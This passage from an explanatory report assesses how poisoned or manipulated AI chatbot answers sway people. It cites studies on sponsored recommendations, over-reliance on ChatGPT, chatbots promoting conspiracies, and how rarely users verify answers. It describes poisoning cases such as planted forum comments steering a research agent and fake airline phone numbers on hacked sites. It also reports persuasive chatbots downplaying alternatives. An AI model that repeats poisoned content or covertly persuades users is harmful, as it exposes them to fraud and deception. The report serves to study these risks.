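The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot.

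In this experiment, the shop controlled the chatbot's instructions, which a poisoner normally cannot do. A planted forum comment that gets a restaurant added to a list is closer to the neutral listing, which hardly affected choices. A comment that makes a research agent call the restaurant "highly recommended" is somewhere between the two.

The persuasive chatbots also played down the alternatives. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. A comment praising one restaurant gives an agent no reason to play down other restaurants, so the 61.2% is probably too high an estimate for poisoning. The test also covered only inexpensive books that participants did not pay for, and people may be more careful with larger purchases.

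### Plain factual questions

The weak effect of covert political argument may not apply to factual questions. Someone who asks about a tax policy often has an opinion already and can hear other views from friends or the news, but a person looking for an airline's phone number doesn't know it and has no opinion about it.

Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the University of Pennsylvania. Participants answered reasoning and knowledge questions and could consult ChatGPT. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Participants could have caught some of these errors by thinking the question through, but thinking can't reveal that a phone number is wrong. A caller may still become suspicious during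 the call, though, like the customer in RBS's example who hung up when asked for a bank routing number.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots substantially raised or lowered belief, depending on which side they argued, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, but the victim of a poisoned answer may never receive one.

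### How often people check

Estimates of how often people check chatbot answers vary widely because researchers measure different behaviour. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 used chatbots for health information. About a fifth of those 63 said they cross-checked what they read, and almost half said they followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines and health websites. The sample is small, and the answers depend on people's memory.

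Conversation records don't rely on users' memory. According to Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, an Arabic report on a Rutgers University study, researchers examined 3.9 million conversations from about 74,000 people in the United States. In conversations about politics, law and government, users disputed an answer in 1.6% and asked for evidence in 0.22%, or about one in 450. These figures understate checking because they leave out anyone who opened a link or searched elsewhere without mentioning it.

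People check more when checking is easy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people false health answers, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Nearly half of those offered a verification button used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and a small warning icon alone did not lower it. Participants also found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

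Opening the cited page does not always expose a manipulated answer. A reader who follows the link given for a fake airline phone number to a hacked university website finds the same number on a site that looks trustworthy. To catch the fake, the reader would need to check an independent source, such as the airline's own website. Opening the link would have worked better against Germain's hot-dog ranking, because the page was on the supposed champion's personal site.

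Many people overlook labels saying that AI wrote a text. Hedrih's *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* describes a German experiment in which 774 people read short texts about nutrition. Of those whose text carried a note saying that ChatGPT had written it, 59% said the text named no source. Noticing a label may not help much. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports that the views of 1,601 Americans moved by nearly 10 points on average after they read an AI-written policy argument, whether or not a label attributed it to AI. More than 90% of those who saw an AI or human label believed the label.

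DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a more specific warning had some effect. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Telling participants beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. In the writing experiment, though, warnings about bias did not help. In any case, an operator who doesn't know which answers are poisoned could only give a general warning, and would have to put it on good answers too.

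### Lasting beliefs and single acts

An attacker who wants to change someone's vote by changing their political opinion needs the new opinion to last until election day. In other attacks, the victim has to believe the false or biased answer only until they act on it, whether by paying a fraudster whose phone number they called, buying from a planted restaurant or supplement recommendation, or selling an investment because of a false bankruptcy report. A correction the next day could still restore the political opinion, but it would not cancel the payment or the trade.

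False answers on the same subject can cause different kinds of harm. A false answer about the date of an election could stop someone from voting without changing their political opinions. A false claim about a supplement could lead to one purchase or to months of use, depending on how long the buyer believes it.

Studies of opinion are also a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour. A chatbot that barely changes someone's opinion could therefore still get them to act.

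Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also measured real behavior in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In the paper's last study, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. Both sets of experiments used AI systems that were trying to persuade, so they show that a conversation can prompt people to act, but they don't measure how often a poisoned search answer would.

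### Small averages and large losses

The average loss can be small even when a few people lose a lot. In the earlier example, a chatbot gives 200 of 10,000 customers a false phone number for an airline. If half of them call and one caller in 20 loses $4,500, five people lose a total of $22,500, but the average loss across all 10,000 customers is only $2.25.

All of these figures are invented except the $4,500, which was charged to Marcia Hannon's card. At the same rate, an experiment with 3,160 people would include one or two victims, too few to measure reliably. But the fraudster would have taken $22,500, at $4,500 from each victim.

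A 1-point shift in political opinion among the same 10,000 people would mean a net change of about 100 answers to a yes-or-no question. The shift would matter to an election only if it lasted and affected how people voted, and if the result was very close. The propagandist needs many small changes in the same direction, whereas five customers losing money can be enough for the fraudster.
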